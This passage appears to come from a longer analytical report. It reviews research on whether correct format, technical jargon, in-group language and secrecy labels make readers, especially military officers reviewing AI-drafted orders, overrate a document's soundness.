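Among the human drafts, 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones have correct form, so seeing it triples the odds that a draft is good, from 1:1 to 3:1. Among the machine drafts, 95% of both good and bad ones have correct form, so the odds stay at 1:1 and form is no longer evidence of competence.

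Bad form also loses its value as evidence when a machine writes the drafts. Only 10 of the 80 human drafts that look wrong are sound, so a busy reader could send all 80 back and reject few sound ones, but half of the machine drafts that look wrong are sound.

The last row of the table is probably the most realistic, because a headquarters will receive both kinds of draft and may not know which is which. A reader who keeps the old rule will then overestimate soundness by 15 points on average. Adjusting to 60% corrects the average but underrates officers who wrote their own orders, whose correct-looking drafts are still sound 75% of the time.

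### Long words in scientific papers

The largest measured case of such a change comes from science. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) from three archives, dated January 2018 to June 2024. One aim was to find out whether complex prose still went with good research once a model could write such prose.

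To detect machine help, the researchers took abstracts written before ChatGPT existed and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them. Some words were more common in the rewritten versions. From these differences the researchers estimated what share of the sentences in each later abstract a model had modified, and they counted a preprint as machine-assisted if the share was above 10%. The estimates correlated at 0.64 with those of GPTZero, a commercial detector. For complexity, they reversed the sign of the Flesch reading ease score:

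$$\text{complexity} = 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 206.835$$

Their measure of quality was whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024.

This part of the study used about 264,000 manuscripts from 2023 and later. Among papers without detected machine help, those with more complex abstracts were more likely to be published, but among machine-assisted papers they were less likely to be. Kusumegi and colleagues found this reversal in all three archives and in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference. The reversal came mainly from longer words and hardly at all from longer sentences, which makes it more relevant to doctrinal wording, since that is largely prescribed vocabulary.

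The effect was small. In arXiv, the largest archive, the coefficients imply that 20 more points of complexity, or about one extra syllable in every four words, went with 8% higher odds of publication for unassisted papers and 16% lower odds for assisted ones. When the researchers adjusted for field and month of posting, both differences shrank to about 4%. Even when papers were written without assistance, a reader would have gained little by judging them by their long words.

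The reversal also has more than one possible explanation. Publication depends on reviewers, and some may have recognised machine prose and marked it down. In that case, the assisted papers with long words did not necessarily contain weaker research. Authors who leave their wording to a model may also differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure, and the detector probably misses text that people have heavily edited.

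On either explanation, the reviewers gave lower marks to papers with complex machine prose, so the prose did not fool them. The study is therefore evidence that a cue can lose its validity, but not that expert readers keep trusting it after that. Reviewers typically have weeks to read a paper, whereas a commander may have an hour to read a plan.

### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

Records of job applications are a better test of readers because they include both the employer's decision and how the work turned out. Galdin and Silbert studied about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. A language model scored the proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how well the worker had tailored them to the job.

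Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value better proposals, since the workers who wrote them more often finished the job with a five-star rating. Workers spent only a minute and a half on average reading the post and writing the proposal, so a signal can be informative even when it takes little effort to produce.

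In April 2023 the website added a tool that writes a proposal at the click of a button. Its proposals scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals written before ChatGPT. By the spring and summer of 2024, the score no longer predicted five-star work, and its value to employers had fallen to $14.85.

The data suggest, but are too limited to establish, that these employers were still giving weight to a signal that had become worthless, as officers do according to the fourth premise. The later comparison included only 1,659 hired workers, and within its margin of error, each point of the score could have kept nearly half of its old predictive value. Employers were giving each point about a third of its old weight, so they may have discounted it by roughly the right amount.

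In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied more than five million proposals for web programming and internet marketing jobs, submitted on the same website in the months around the tool's launch. They measured tailoring by the overlap in keywords between the proposal and the job post. They counted a callback when an employer opened a private conversation with a worker. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, with most of the change coming within a month. The link between tailoring and job offers disappeared.

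Employers also discounted proposals that workers had written without the tool. The link with callbacks fell by 36% for these and by 70% for proposals written with it. Some workers who didn't use the tool may have used ChatGPT elsewhere, but the pattern fits readers discounting every proposal when only some are machine-written.

These results are hard to apply to military documents. Tailoring is partly content, because a worker has to read the job post to do it. Galdin and Silbert scored good grammar, a professional tone and the mention of relevant skills and experience separately from tailoring, and even before ChatGPT employers gave no measurable weight to these as a group. Grammar and tone are closer to doctrinal register than tailoring is. But a freelance coder has no prescribed format to follow, so an employer has less reason to care about form than an officer does.

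An experiment with cover letters also suggests that readers may credit good form without acting on it. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues had 137 students at Dutch universities write to one of four large companies, some with ChatGPT and some without. The companies' recruiters, who did not know about the two groups, rated the ChatGPT group's letters about 0.2 standard deviations higher. Weaker applicants gained most. But ChatGPT did not improve applicants' chances of an interview, because it mostly helped with standard parts such as the opening and closing. Recruiters cared more about the applicant's motivation and the letter's clarity, which had not improved. Similarly, an officer might call a plan professional but reject it because of its concept of operations.

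In a second experiment, 401 recruiters did no better than chance at identifying letters from applicants with access to ChatGPT. If readers cannot identify machine prose, they can discount it only by giving less weight to everyone's writing.

### Could the old rule still work?

When a person writes an order, it is reasonable to take the headings as evidence that somebody considered the required subjects. A paragraph on evacuating casualties, for example, usually means that the author thought about casualties. A model writes the paragraph because the format calls for one. The reader still gets an evacuation plan to check, which is better than a blank, but cannot infer that anyone compared it with the map.

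If the headings still have some value as evidence, machine drafts with correct form should have better content than those with faulty form. Suppose that 95% of sound machine drafts and 80% of unsound ones had correct form. Correct form would then raise the chance that a draft is sound from 50% to 54%, a small fraction of the old gain. The gain may be even smaller, since the models in MA-Bench rarely put anything under the wrong heading but differed widely in how much they got right.

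Better models may also improve form and content together. Suppose 80% of machine drafts were sound, and 95% of sound and unsound drafts alike still had correct form. A draft with correct form would then have an 80% chance of being sound, and an officer who assumed 75% would be underrating it. The best tool in the Air Force's DASH experiments, with 97% of its plans valid, would deserve even more trust. But an officer who knows that 80% of drafts are sound could still overrate one by treating its correct form as further evidence. Tripling the odds for that reason would raise the estimate to 92%. If this objection is correct, high ratings of machine drafts will be accurate on average, but they should not rise further when the wording is more doctrinal.

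Machine help can even make good authors easier to recognise. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports experiments on hiring and start-up investment in which people wrote pitches with or without ChatGPT and evaluators estimated each writer's expertise. Access to ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4 to 9%, because on average it helped less expert writers slightly more, which narrowed the gap between their pitches and the experts'. Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, it helped the experts more, and the evaluators became more accurate.

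Either could happen on a staff. The plans officer at Fort Polk gave the tool far more to work with than a novice could have. If experienced planners gain more from these tools, good and bad planners' drafts will differ more in content. The format would be the same in both, so readers would have to look at the content to notice the difference.

The best-supported objection is that readers learn that correct form has become weaker evidence of competence. If so, officers will over-rate machine-drafted documents most when the tools are new, and less as they get used to them. Cui and colleagues found that employers who had hired on the website before the launch reduced the weight they gave to tailoring by 51%, while employers without that experience reduced it by 28.5%. Few employers hire repeatedly there, so most could not have learned from disappointing hires. They may have read about ChatGPT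 or noticed how many polished proposals they were getting.

A commander usually reads one order from one staff and has little to compare it with, whereas an employer on the website sees about 50 bids for a job side by side and can easily notice a sudden rise in polish. But the commander knows the staff, can question them and may find out in an exercise whether their plans work. The section chiefs at Fort Polk knew that AI had helped with the drafts and checked them accordingly.

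Readers who stop trusting form need evidence that AI cannot easily supply, such as a supervised work trial. After the tool's launch, employers gave 22% more weight to a worker's reputation on the website when choosing whom to contact. In Cowgill and colleagues' experiments, evaluators wanted more background checks and other costly evidence when writers had access to ChatGPT. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) shows that as applicants differ more in their ability to manipulate what they submit, the best hiring rule moves towards using qualifications and work history alone. In the model in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026), easy imitation can make written work uninformative or force able people to produce much more impressive work to stand out.

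For a staff officer, the nearest equivalents are a record of good plans and the ability to answer questions about this one. If officers learn as the employers did, these should count for more and the document's polish for less. The change would be hardest on capable newcomers. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which proposals carried no information, and employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This has not shown up in practice so far. Cui and colleagues found no change in the job completion rate in the first months after the launch. Still, a lieutenant with no record, who could once impress with a well-written order, might find it harder to do so.

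## Technical vocabulary and the gaps it seems to fill

An order that uses "seize" and "secure" may seem better reasoned than the same order in everyday words. Psychologists have tested whether such terms have this effect, mostly with explanations of scientific facts and mostly on readers who did not know the terms. In these studies, technical vocabulary helped weak explanations more than sound ones and impressed laypeople more than experts. Officers know most of the vocabulary in an order, so it is hard to judge how much these findings apply to them.

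### Jargon in circular, minimal and complete explanations

Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, carried out nine experiments with 6,698 people from an online recruitment service. They registered every study in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. In each of the first three experiments, more than 700 participants read explanations of unfamiliar phenomena, for example why scented candles cause bladder cancer. (The question took the link for granted.)

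The three experiments differed in how fully the explanations described the mechanism. A circular explanation only restated the link, that burning the candles changes how bladder cells replicate and this leads to cancer. A minimal one referred vaguely to "a series of physical, chemical and biological changes" that makes the cells multiply out of control. A complete one gave the steps: the candles release dangerous chemicals, which attach to genetic material and damage it, and the damage causes the uncontrolled growth.

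Each explanation came in three wordings. The first was plain. The second added jargon, in this case a note that the change affected "base excision repair", one of the ways a cell mends its DNA. The third replaced some of the plain words with jargon and stayed about the same length. Participants rated how satisfying the explanation was on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Explanation | Rating in plain words | Change with added jargon | Change with substituted jargon |
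|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 2.81 | +0.68 | +0.40 |
| Minimal | 3.91 | −0.02 | −0.31 |
| Complete | 4.40 | −0.08 | −0.39 |

The changes of −0.02 and −0.08 are too small to distinguish from zero, so jargon helped only the circular explanations. Even with added jargon, a circular explanation scored only about 3.5, which closes some 43% of the distance to a complete explanation in plain words. Substituted jargon also lowered comprehensibility ratings by 0.48 to 0.94 points, depending on the type of explanation.

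The result for minimal explanations is the hardest to reconcile with the claim about machine-drafted plans. Jargon did not help minimal explanations, and the briefs in MA-Bench, which had many of the facts but only some of the reasoning, were more like minimal explanations than circular ones. But a long brief can be mostly sound and still lack information in a few places. One of the briefs, for example, referred only to "willing regional partners" instead of naming seven governments. The experiments are most relevant to single sentences of this kind. They have little bearing on wrong figures, such as a march time that is 45 minutes too short, because a wrong figure leaves no gap for a term to fill.

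### Why a term seems to complete an explanation

Cruz and Lombrozo propose that laypeople can see the gap in a circular explanation when the wording is plain, but assume that an unfamiliar technical term fills it. A reader who doesn't know what base excision repair is can still suppose that it connects candles to cancer.

To test this, they asked 1,014 people how far each explanation had gaps, meaning that it lacked information it needed to be complete. Adding jargon to circular explanations raised satisfaction by 0.80 points and made them seem to have fewer gaps, but adding it to complete explanations did not raise satisfaction. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through a second variable, the change in perceived gaps accounted for a little over half of the gain.

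Jargon might instead make readers more satisfied by making the author seem like an expert. Participants rated the source as more expert when the text contained jargon, but they did so even for complete explanations, which jargon did not make more satisfying. Perceived expertise therefore cannot explain the whole pattern. It may still explain part of it, because jargon raised perceived expertise more for circular explanations than for complete ones. Participants also answered all the questions about an explanation on one page, so a generally good impression could have influenced both their satisfaction and their judgement of the gaps.

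Readers did not need to know the technical terms to prefer explanations that used them. In one experiment, Cruz and Lombrozo rearranged the letters of the technical words, so that an explanation of why food waste produces greenhouse gases mentioned "dryholysis" and "egenacidosis". Readers still preferred the version with these words, by about 0.4 points. That was roughly half the gain from real jargon in a different group of people, so some readers may have learned something from the real terms.

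In a further experiment, the invented words appeared in a social media post, and each participant rated only one version. This is closer to the situation of a commander, who gets only one draft of a plan. The gain was smaller again, about 0.3 points.

Stronger evidence for gap-filling comes from two experiments that drew participants' attention to the gap. In the first, participants rated an explanation, spent at least 30 seconds answering a question about it and then rated it again. The answer, such as how dangerous chemicals change the replication of cells, appeared only in the complete explanation. For circular explanations, the reported coefficients imply that the advantage of jargon fell from about 0.95 points to about 0.55. In the second, participants wrote their own explanation of the phenomenon, and the advantage fell from about 1.1 points to about 0.5.

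A new group of 421 readers rated the explanations these people wrote. Only 22% of the explanations written after reading jargon still contained any. These scored 0.92 points higher than explanations by people who had read plain text, while those without jargon scored hardly any higher than the plain-text group's. Participants were not assigned to keep the terms, so those who did may simply have been better at explaining. Participants who dropped the jargon were also poor at predicting how others would rate their explanations until they had tried to write them. An officer who has read a draft full of technical terms and feels ready to brief it could likewise discover the gap only when somebody asks a question.

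Cruz and Lombrozo call the ratings inflated but not necessarily irrational. A reader may treat a term as a placeholder for knowledge that some expert has, and in several of the experiments jargon made people more inclined to ask an expert before deciding. That is a good habit in a headquarters, where a commander unsure about a paragraph on fuel can ask the logistics officer, but it works less well if a model wrote the paragraph and the officer cannot explain it either.

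### Brain scans, a meaningless equation and Dr. Fox

Earlier studies used cruder additions but included readers with more expertise. In 2008 Weisberg and colleagues had people rate good explanations of psychological findings, which gave a reason, and bad ones, which only restated the finding. Some versions also included irrelevant neuroscience, such as a statement that brain scans had traced the finding to circuits in the frontal lobe. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) recount in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* that this material raised the ratings of bad explanations among 81 novices and among 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class. It did not raise them among 48 neuroscience experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when they contained it. The students knew some of the vocabulary but were still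 swayed by it, and the same may be true of a new lieutenant.

Väth and colleagues repeated the study online with 430 participants, ranging from people without a high school diploma to 51 postdoctoral researchers, lecturers and professors in neuroscience and related fields. The benefit of irrelevant neuroscience shrank as expertise rose. Their coefficients imply that it disappears somewhere between a science degree and a doctorate in neuroscience, and the experts rated bad explanations lower when they included the neuroscience.

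Expertise helped readers less in recognising a bad explanation. On a scale from −3 to +3, good explanations averaged 0.89 overall and restatements 0.20, and the difference was not measurably larger among experts. Some experts gave a restatement two or three points. The study had usable ratings from 430 people instead of the planned 1,000, so it could have missed a moderate advantage for experts. Experts did much better in Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor's *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019), which recruited 580 people with graduate training in science or philosophy. According to Väth and colleagues, the experts in that study rated good explanations 1.53 and bad ones −0.66. Together, these results suggest that readers who know a field are not impressed by its terms but may still miss the absence of a reason.

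Bennett and McLaughlin pooled 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants and found a mild neuroscience effect among laypeople. The effect was stronger when the same people saw material both with and without neuroscience, and stronger when people rated their satisfaction than when they gave jury verdicts or rated how convincing something was. An officer seldom sees one plan in two wordings, and approving a plan is more like reaching a verdict than reporting satisfaction. Both differences suggest the effect would be smaller in a headquarters than in the laboratory.

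A broader version of the claim has replicated poorly. In 2016 Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor reported that people prefer explanations with irrelevant terms from a more basic science, such as chemistry in a biological explanation. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, could not reproduce this in three preregistered experiments, some of which used the original materials. FORRT's replication database entry, *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, lists another failure, from a student project. That project also found no clear difference between good and bad explanations. This difference was a particularly strong result in the original study, so the project may not have been sensitive enough to settle the question.

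These failures do not directly contradict Cruz and Lombrozo. Their jargon was at least about the right process, while the terms in the reductive studies were irrelevant to the explanation. Doctrinal terms in a machine-drafted order are usually relevant, like Cruz and Lombrozo's jargon. Still, the failures are a reason to be cautious about any general rule that technical words impress people.

Eriksson's experiment in *The nonsense math effect* (2012) separates two kinds of experience that officers may have. In it, 200 people with postgraduate degrees rated the research in two published abstracts from 0 to 100. One abstract, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times. That sentence contained an equation whose symbols corresponded to nothing in the research being rated.

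The equation raised the average rating by 4.7 points. Readers with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated the abstract with the equation 1.3 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. Those from the humanities and social sciences rated it 6.6 points higher, and those from other fields, such as education, 13.9 points higher. Readers who had read over a hundred research reports were no less impressed by the equation. If the same is true of military documents, an officer who has read hundreds of orders will be no harder to impress with the vocabulary of electronic warfare than one who has read ten. Knowing something about electronic warfare would help. The participants were online workers who reported their own degrees, and the effect is small compared with the variation between readers, so the result needs a direct replication.

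The "Dr. Fox" lecture is the most famous study of this kind and the least informative about vocabulary. In the 1973 study, an actor posing as an expert gave a humorous, nonsensical talk on game theory and the education of physicians. Three groups of 11, 11 and 33 people, mainly educators, administrators and mental health professionals, rated him very favourably, and nine said they had read his publications. The study had no control group, and the jargon was combined with jokes, a lively manner and an impressive introduction.

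In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014), Peer and Babad showed the original film to several groups of students, all of which rated the lecturer favourably, even when the researchers left out the introduction. *Reevaluating ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson* (Kurtz, 2014) reports the same result for a class of graduate students who had studied game theory. But when Peer and Babad asked the students whether they had learned anything, almost all said no, so the favourable ratings did not mean that the content had fooled them. An officer could likewise rate a draft highly for professionalism while knowing that it contains no usable plan, and a study that asked only for an overall rating would count this as over-rating.

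### Lay readers who trusted technical wording less

Studies of online health advice have found that jargon can also make readers trust an author less. *How Experts' Use of Medical Technical Jargon* (2018) reports an experiment in which 98 people read experts' forum posts about ten nutrition myths. When the posts contained a lot of medical jargon, readers thought the experts more competent but also less honest and less well-meaning, and the effect on perceived competence was the largest. Readers also found the information slightly more credible when the wording suited the forum's audience, with technical language for medical professionals and everyday language for the public. This last result is weak because it would miss the usual significance threshold on a standard two-sided test.

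In Thon and Jucks's *Believing in Expertise* (2017), 127 people judged health information written in technical or everyday language by authors with or without medical credentials. Credentials made an author seem more expert and the information more credible. Technical language made the author seem less honest and the information less credible, and readers were unaware of its influence.

Part of the conflict with Cruz and Lombrozo comes from what the researchers measured. A reader can find an author competent and still suspect that the author is showing off or hiding something. The third premise concerns competence, and the forum study also found that jargon makes an author seem more competent. But a commander's decision also depends on trust, and a loss of trust could cancel that gain.

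Officers probably would not penalize doctrinal wording this way. Technical language was sometimes unsuited to the lay readers in the health studies, but an order in doctrinal terms is written for people who have learned them. An officer may even count plain wording against the author, since professional vocabulary can also mark a writer as a member of the profession. This is an inference from the studies' results on matching language to the audience, as neither study included readers who shared the author's profession.

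### Where officers are lay readers and where they are not

Cruz and Lombrozo expect that better-informed or more sceptical readers could respond differently, because the effect probably depends on readers assuming that the jargon is legitimate and relevant. An infantry officer knows what "seize" means without having to assume anything, and can look for the force that is supposed to do it.

The same officer is a layperson when reading other parts of the plan. A brigade order has annexes on signals, medical support, engineering and electronic warfare, and hardly anyone knows all of these vocabularies. A human author from the wrong branch would probably get the terms wrong, but a language model can write every annex in the appropriate language. An officer reading an unfamiliar annex is much like Eriksson's social scientists, who had long experience of the type of document but too little knowledge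 of the subject. The findings on lay readers apply with few adjustments, though the officer has more reason to care about the result than someone paid 70 cents to fill in an online questionnaire.

The research supports two opposite predictions about terms that officers know. Familiar terms could help them notice that a sentence is empty, or could keep them from noticing. The neuroscience experts and Eriksson's readers with technical degrees fit the first prediction, but the additions in those studies were irrelevant, and an expert can dismiss irrelevant material on sight. A machine-drafted order is harder to judge because the term belongs in the sentence and only the reasoning behind it is missing. Cruz and Lombrozo studied relevant terms with missing reasoning, but their readers were laypeople. None of these studies gave experts a relevant, familiar term without the reasoning behind it,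 which is the case that matters most for officers.

The other prediction is that an officer who reads a familiar term will fill in the missing plan from experience. A layperson who reads "base excision repair" can only assume that an explanation exists, but an expert can produce one and may then credit the author with it. Väth and colleagues cite work on the "curse of expertise", the tendency of experts to overestimate how well they understand their own field. That work offers some indirect support for the prediction, because readers who overestimate their understanding may also be slow to notice that the document has not provided it.

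### One sentence read in two ways

The following example is an inference from these studies and has not been tried on officers. Suppose that a brigade is about to attack a bridge. An enemy tank company waits in reserve in a village, and two roads lead from the village to the bridge. A model drafts this sentence:

> Second Battalion fixes the enemy reserve in order to shape the battlefield for the brigade's attack.

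In US military usage, to *fix* an enemy force is to prevent it from moving from a particular place for a particular time. *Shape* is much broader and covers almost any action that creates good conditions for the main effort. In plain words, the sentence might read:

> Second Battalion keeps the enemy tanks in the village, which helps the brigade's attack.

An officer who applies the definition of "fix" will want to know where the battalion must hold the tanks and for how long. The draft doesn't mention the roads, gives no time and assigns the battalion no artillery or anti-tank weapons. "Shape the battlefield" adds only that the attack will benefit. This officer should rate the doctrinal version no higher than the plain one, and perhaps lower, because the precise verb makes the missing details easier to notice.

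Another officer once fixed a reserve on an exercise, with artillery on the only road out and anti-tank teams overlooking it. Reading "fixes" in the draft, the officer remembers that plan and credits the draft with it. The plan is a good one, so the sentence seems competent, and the officer does not notice that this village has a second road.

The plain version might prompt the second officer to ask how the battalion will do it, since "keeps the enemy tanks in the village" does not name a technique. But an experienced officer could just as easily translate it into "fix" and remember the same exercise. The officer would then over-rate both versions equally. The draft would still seem better than it is, but the wording would not be the cause, so the third premise would be false for this sentence.

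The missing method may not be a fault. An order is supposed to leave subordinates some discretion, so a brigade can properly tell a battalion to fix the reserve and let it decide how. But the brigade staff should have worked out whether one battalion has the means to block two roads in time, and the reader of a machine draft cannot assume that anyone did.

Asking the second officer "How will Second Battalion hold them there?" would serve the same purpose as the follow-up question in Cruz and Lombrozo's experiment, as long as the officer has to find the answer in the draft. An officer who answers from memory may become more confident in the draft. Armies already use backbriefs, in which subordinates tell the commander how they intend to carry out their tasks. These could reveal the second road, but they normally take place after the commander has issued the order, when the staff has less time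 to change it.

The two predictions also differ on which officers are most likely to be impressed by empty sentences. If knowing the terms helps officers notice such sentences, a colonel should be harder to impress than a lieutenant, as the neuroscience professors were harder to impress than the novices. If officers fill the gaps from experience, the colonel could be easier to impress, because a colonel remembers more plans to fill them with.

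## Sounding like a member of the profession

An officer who reads "Second Battalion fixes the enemy reserve" can conclude that the author knows how to hold an enemy force in place, and that the author is a fellow officer who went through the same schools and answers to the same commanders. Either can be true without the other. A civilian historian may know a great deal about river crossings and still write "the troops go over at dawn", while a lieutenant three weeks out of training may write a flawless order without ever having moved a battalion across a river.

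In-group language is speech or writing that marks the author as a member of the reader's group. For officers, it includes doctrinal register as well as slang and abbreviations that no manual prescribes. Membership gives readers a reason for trust beyond expertise, because a fellow officer presumably wants the operation to succeed and will have to answer for a bad plan. Correct form is poor evidence of honesty, but readers who take it as a sign of membership could still become more trusting.

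### Messages from the reader's own group

Communication accommodation theory, which the psychologist Howard Giles began to develop in the 1970s, describes how people adjust their language to the people they are talking to. Speakers converge when they want to get closer to a listener, for example by picking up the listener's accent or vocabulary, and diverge when they want to keep their distance. In a review of the theory's first decade, Giles, Mulac and colleagues recall a study in a bilingual setting in which listeners thought better of speakers who seemed to try harder to converge, and converged more in return.

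On this theory, officers may warm to a civilian contractor who makes the effort to write about fuel in the army's terms, whether or not the fuel figures are right. The theory is less useful for explaining how two majors on the same staff respond to each other's writing, since they are following a common standard rather than adjusting to each other.

Experiments on in-group persuasion usually tell people which group a message comes from instead of signalling it through language. In *Selective Self-Categorization*, Wyer (2010) had 95 American students, all Republicans or Democrats, read an argument attributed to their own party or the other one. The argument was for or against either legalising euthanasia or requiring five years' worth of credits for a college degree instead of four. The students then rated their own view from −3 to +3.

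Support for euthanasia averaged 1.69 among students who read a case for it from their own party and −0.88 among those who read one from the other party. Among students who read a case against it, support averaged 0.00 when the case came from their own party and 1.75 when it came from the other. Both groups leaned towards their own party's side. They also rated the argument and its source 1.24 points higher when the source was their own party. On degree requirements, the party made no measurable difference to either. Wyer concludes that a group has this advantage with its members only on matters to which the group is relevant. The military profession is clearly relevant to an attack on a bridge, so membership should help an author most in a document like an operations order.

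A reader who trusts the source might check the arguments less, or might check them more because they seem worth the effort. Researchers can tell which by varying the strength of the arguments, as in the study of the compulsory final exam, because strength matters most to readers who weigh them. In experiments that Diane Mackie and colleagues published in 1990, argument strength mattered when the arguments came from the reader's own group but not when they came from another, so membership made people check more. Two years later, as Wyer recounts, Mackie and colleagues reported that people examined their own group's arguments only if they did not already know which position the group would take. If they knew, they tended to adopt it without much scrutiny.

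If this applies to staffs, how closely a commander reads depends on the document. A commander who opens a logistics estimate may not know what the section will recommend, and may read it more closely because a trusted section wrote it. By the time the order arrives, the commander has approved the course of action and knows what the order will say. But a model can still introduce errors, such as phase lines in the wrong sequence, when it turns the approved plan into a five-paragraph order.

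Familiarity may have a similar effect. Garcia-Marques and Mackie, in *The Feeling of Familiarity as a Regulator of Persuasive Processing*, found that strong arguments changed people's attitudes more than weak ones only if the message was new to them. People who had already met its content in an unrelated task responded to strong and weak arguments alike. Officers have seen the headings of an order many times, but the researchers repeated a message's content, not its layout, so applying the finding to order formats is a guess.

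One pair of experiments comes closer to doctrinal register because it varied how typical of the group an argument seemed. In *Prototypicality of arguments and conformity to ingroup norms*, Van Knippenberg and Wilke (1992) showed 95 psychology students at Leiden two sets of arguments about university entrance exams, one for and one against. They told the students that one set represented their fellow students' views and the other did not. The students rated the quality of whichever set was labeled representative about a point higher on a 1-to-7 scale.

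In a second experiment, 139 law students each read only one set, and the label no longer affected their quality ratings. They still moved towards what they believed their group thought. A commander who receives a single draft is more like these law students, and may go along with a plan that sounds like the profession's usual view without rating its reasoning any higher.

In all these studies, the researchers told readers which group the author belonged to. An officer reading an unsigned draft has to infer the group from the wording, which could make the effect much weaker.

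### Lower status, more jargon

Heavy use of professional vocabulary can be a sign of low standing. In nine studies published in 2020, Zachariah Brown, Eric Anicich and Adam Galinsky found that people of lower status used more jargon than people of higher status. In an analysis of 64,000 dissertations, titles from lower-status universities contained more jargon than those from higher-status ones. Experiments then established that low status was a cause. People whom the researchers gave a low-status position used more jargon, even in live conversation, because they cared more about how the audience would judge them and less about being clear. They used acronyms and legal language in the same way.

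The same researchers later studied the titles of conference posters. *Local and Global Status Insecurities Independently Predict Compensatory Jargon Use* (Galinsky, Brown and Anicich, 2024) reports that an author's institution and rank among the co-authors each predicted jargon separately. A junior member of a prestigious team may therefore use about as much jargon as a senior member of an obscure one.

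Jargon can still exclude complete outsiders, who don't know the words. Among people who know them, heavy use suggests a junior author. Suppose one staff estimate is full of abbreviations and another says "we run out of fuel on Tuesday". On this evidence, a reader should guess that the second author has the higher rank. The guess would be less reliable for an operations order, because doctrine requires everyone to write "seize" and "secure", and authors can choose only whether to use optional phrases like "shape the battlefield". It would be worthless for a machine draft, because no junior officer anxious about status chose the words.

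Matthew Warren, who edits the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, pointed out that the 2020 studies explain why people use jargon to impress, but not whether the audience is impressed or sees through it. That may depend on the speaker's status. In a Columbia Business School announcement, the lead author mentions other research by the team in which audiences were more likely to dismiss the same words as jargon when a low-status person used them.

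Dayton and Dragojevic (2024) found a similar difference between accents in *Effects of Jargon and Source Accent on Receptivity to Science Communication*. In their experiment, Americans heard a speaker with either a standard American or a Hispanic accent describe science with or without jargon. Jargon made both speakers harder to follow, especially the one with the Hispanic accent, but it lowered the credibility of the speaker and the message only when the accent was Hispanic.

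The researchers' analysis suggests that listeners held the combination of accent and jargon against speakers because it was hard to take in. If that is the cause, a machine-drafted order will escape the penalty, since it is easy to read and has no accent. But listeners may instead have been penalizing outsiders for using insiders' words, in which case the penalty could return as soon as an officer learns that a machine wrote the draft.

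### Papers stamped secret

An order also has marks of its institution, such as the unit's name, a signature block and a security classification at the top and bottom of each page. Good experiments exist only for the classification. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on whether people infer the quality of information from its secrecy.

According to *how secrecy can distort data* (2013), a press account of the work, the first experiment had 97 Americans from an online work site play a State Department adviser. For each of four foreign politicians, participants read one good fact and one bad fact and rated, from 1 to 5, whether the United States should support that politician's campaign. The average was 2.53 when the researchers described the bad fact as classified and the good one as public, and 3.01 when they reversed the labels.

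In the second experiment, 56 students at the University of Colorado read two real policy papers from 1995 about a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. One came from the State Department and the other from the National Security Council, and they argued opposite sides. Researchers told each student that one of the papers, chosen at random, had once been secret. Richey (2013) reports in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* that the supposedly secret papers averaged 7.46 for quality on an 11-point scale and the public ones 6.93.

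The press account gives separate figures for the National Security Council's paper, which scored 8 as a secret document and 6.89 as a public one. If the two groups of students were about the same size, the State Department's paper must have scored roughly 6.9 with the secret label and 7.0 without it. The whole gain would then have come from the National Security Council's paper. Perhaps a secret label impresses people more when the paper comes from a body they associate with secrets, but with fewer than 30 students in each group, the difference between the papers could also be chance.

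The third experiment used a 1978 National Security Council memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (Schneier, 2013) quotes the researchers' account, in which people who believed the memo had been secret found it more useful, important and accurate, and thought the council had acted more wisely in relying on it. The secrecy marking improved their opinion of the people who used the document, which is close to the third premise's claim about doctrinal form.

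None of the known samples consisted of officials. People who handle classified papers every day may discount the classification stamp because they have seen many dull papers that carry it, or they may give it more weight because they have learned that the best information usually carries it.

In a comment on Richey's article, a reader signing as Dick Heuer objected that trusting secret information more is a mistake only if it is no better than public information. The objection is sound outside the experiment. The experimenters assigned the labels at random, so the labels were uninformative, but the participants could not have known this. Whether the habit misleads officials depends on the label's cue validity, as it does for doctrinal form. For machine drafts that validity is doubtful, because a document takes its classification from the information in it, so even a model's bad summary of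 secret reports is secret.

### Lawyers and plain contracts

A study of how lawyers read legalese, their own professional register, is the nearest civilian counterpart to the missing experiment on officers. Eric Martínez, Frank Mollica and Edward Gibson gave lawyers contract extracts with the same meaning in two wordings, traditional legalese and a simplified version. MIT News' *Even lawyers don't like legalese* reports that a first group of 105 lawyers remembered about 45% of the legalese and more than 50% of the simplified text. A second group of over 100 rated the simplified contracts as better in quality, equally enforceable and more likely to win a client's agreement. They were also more willing to hire the writer of the simplified version.

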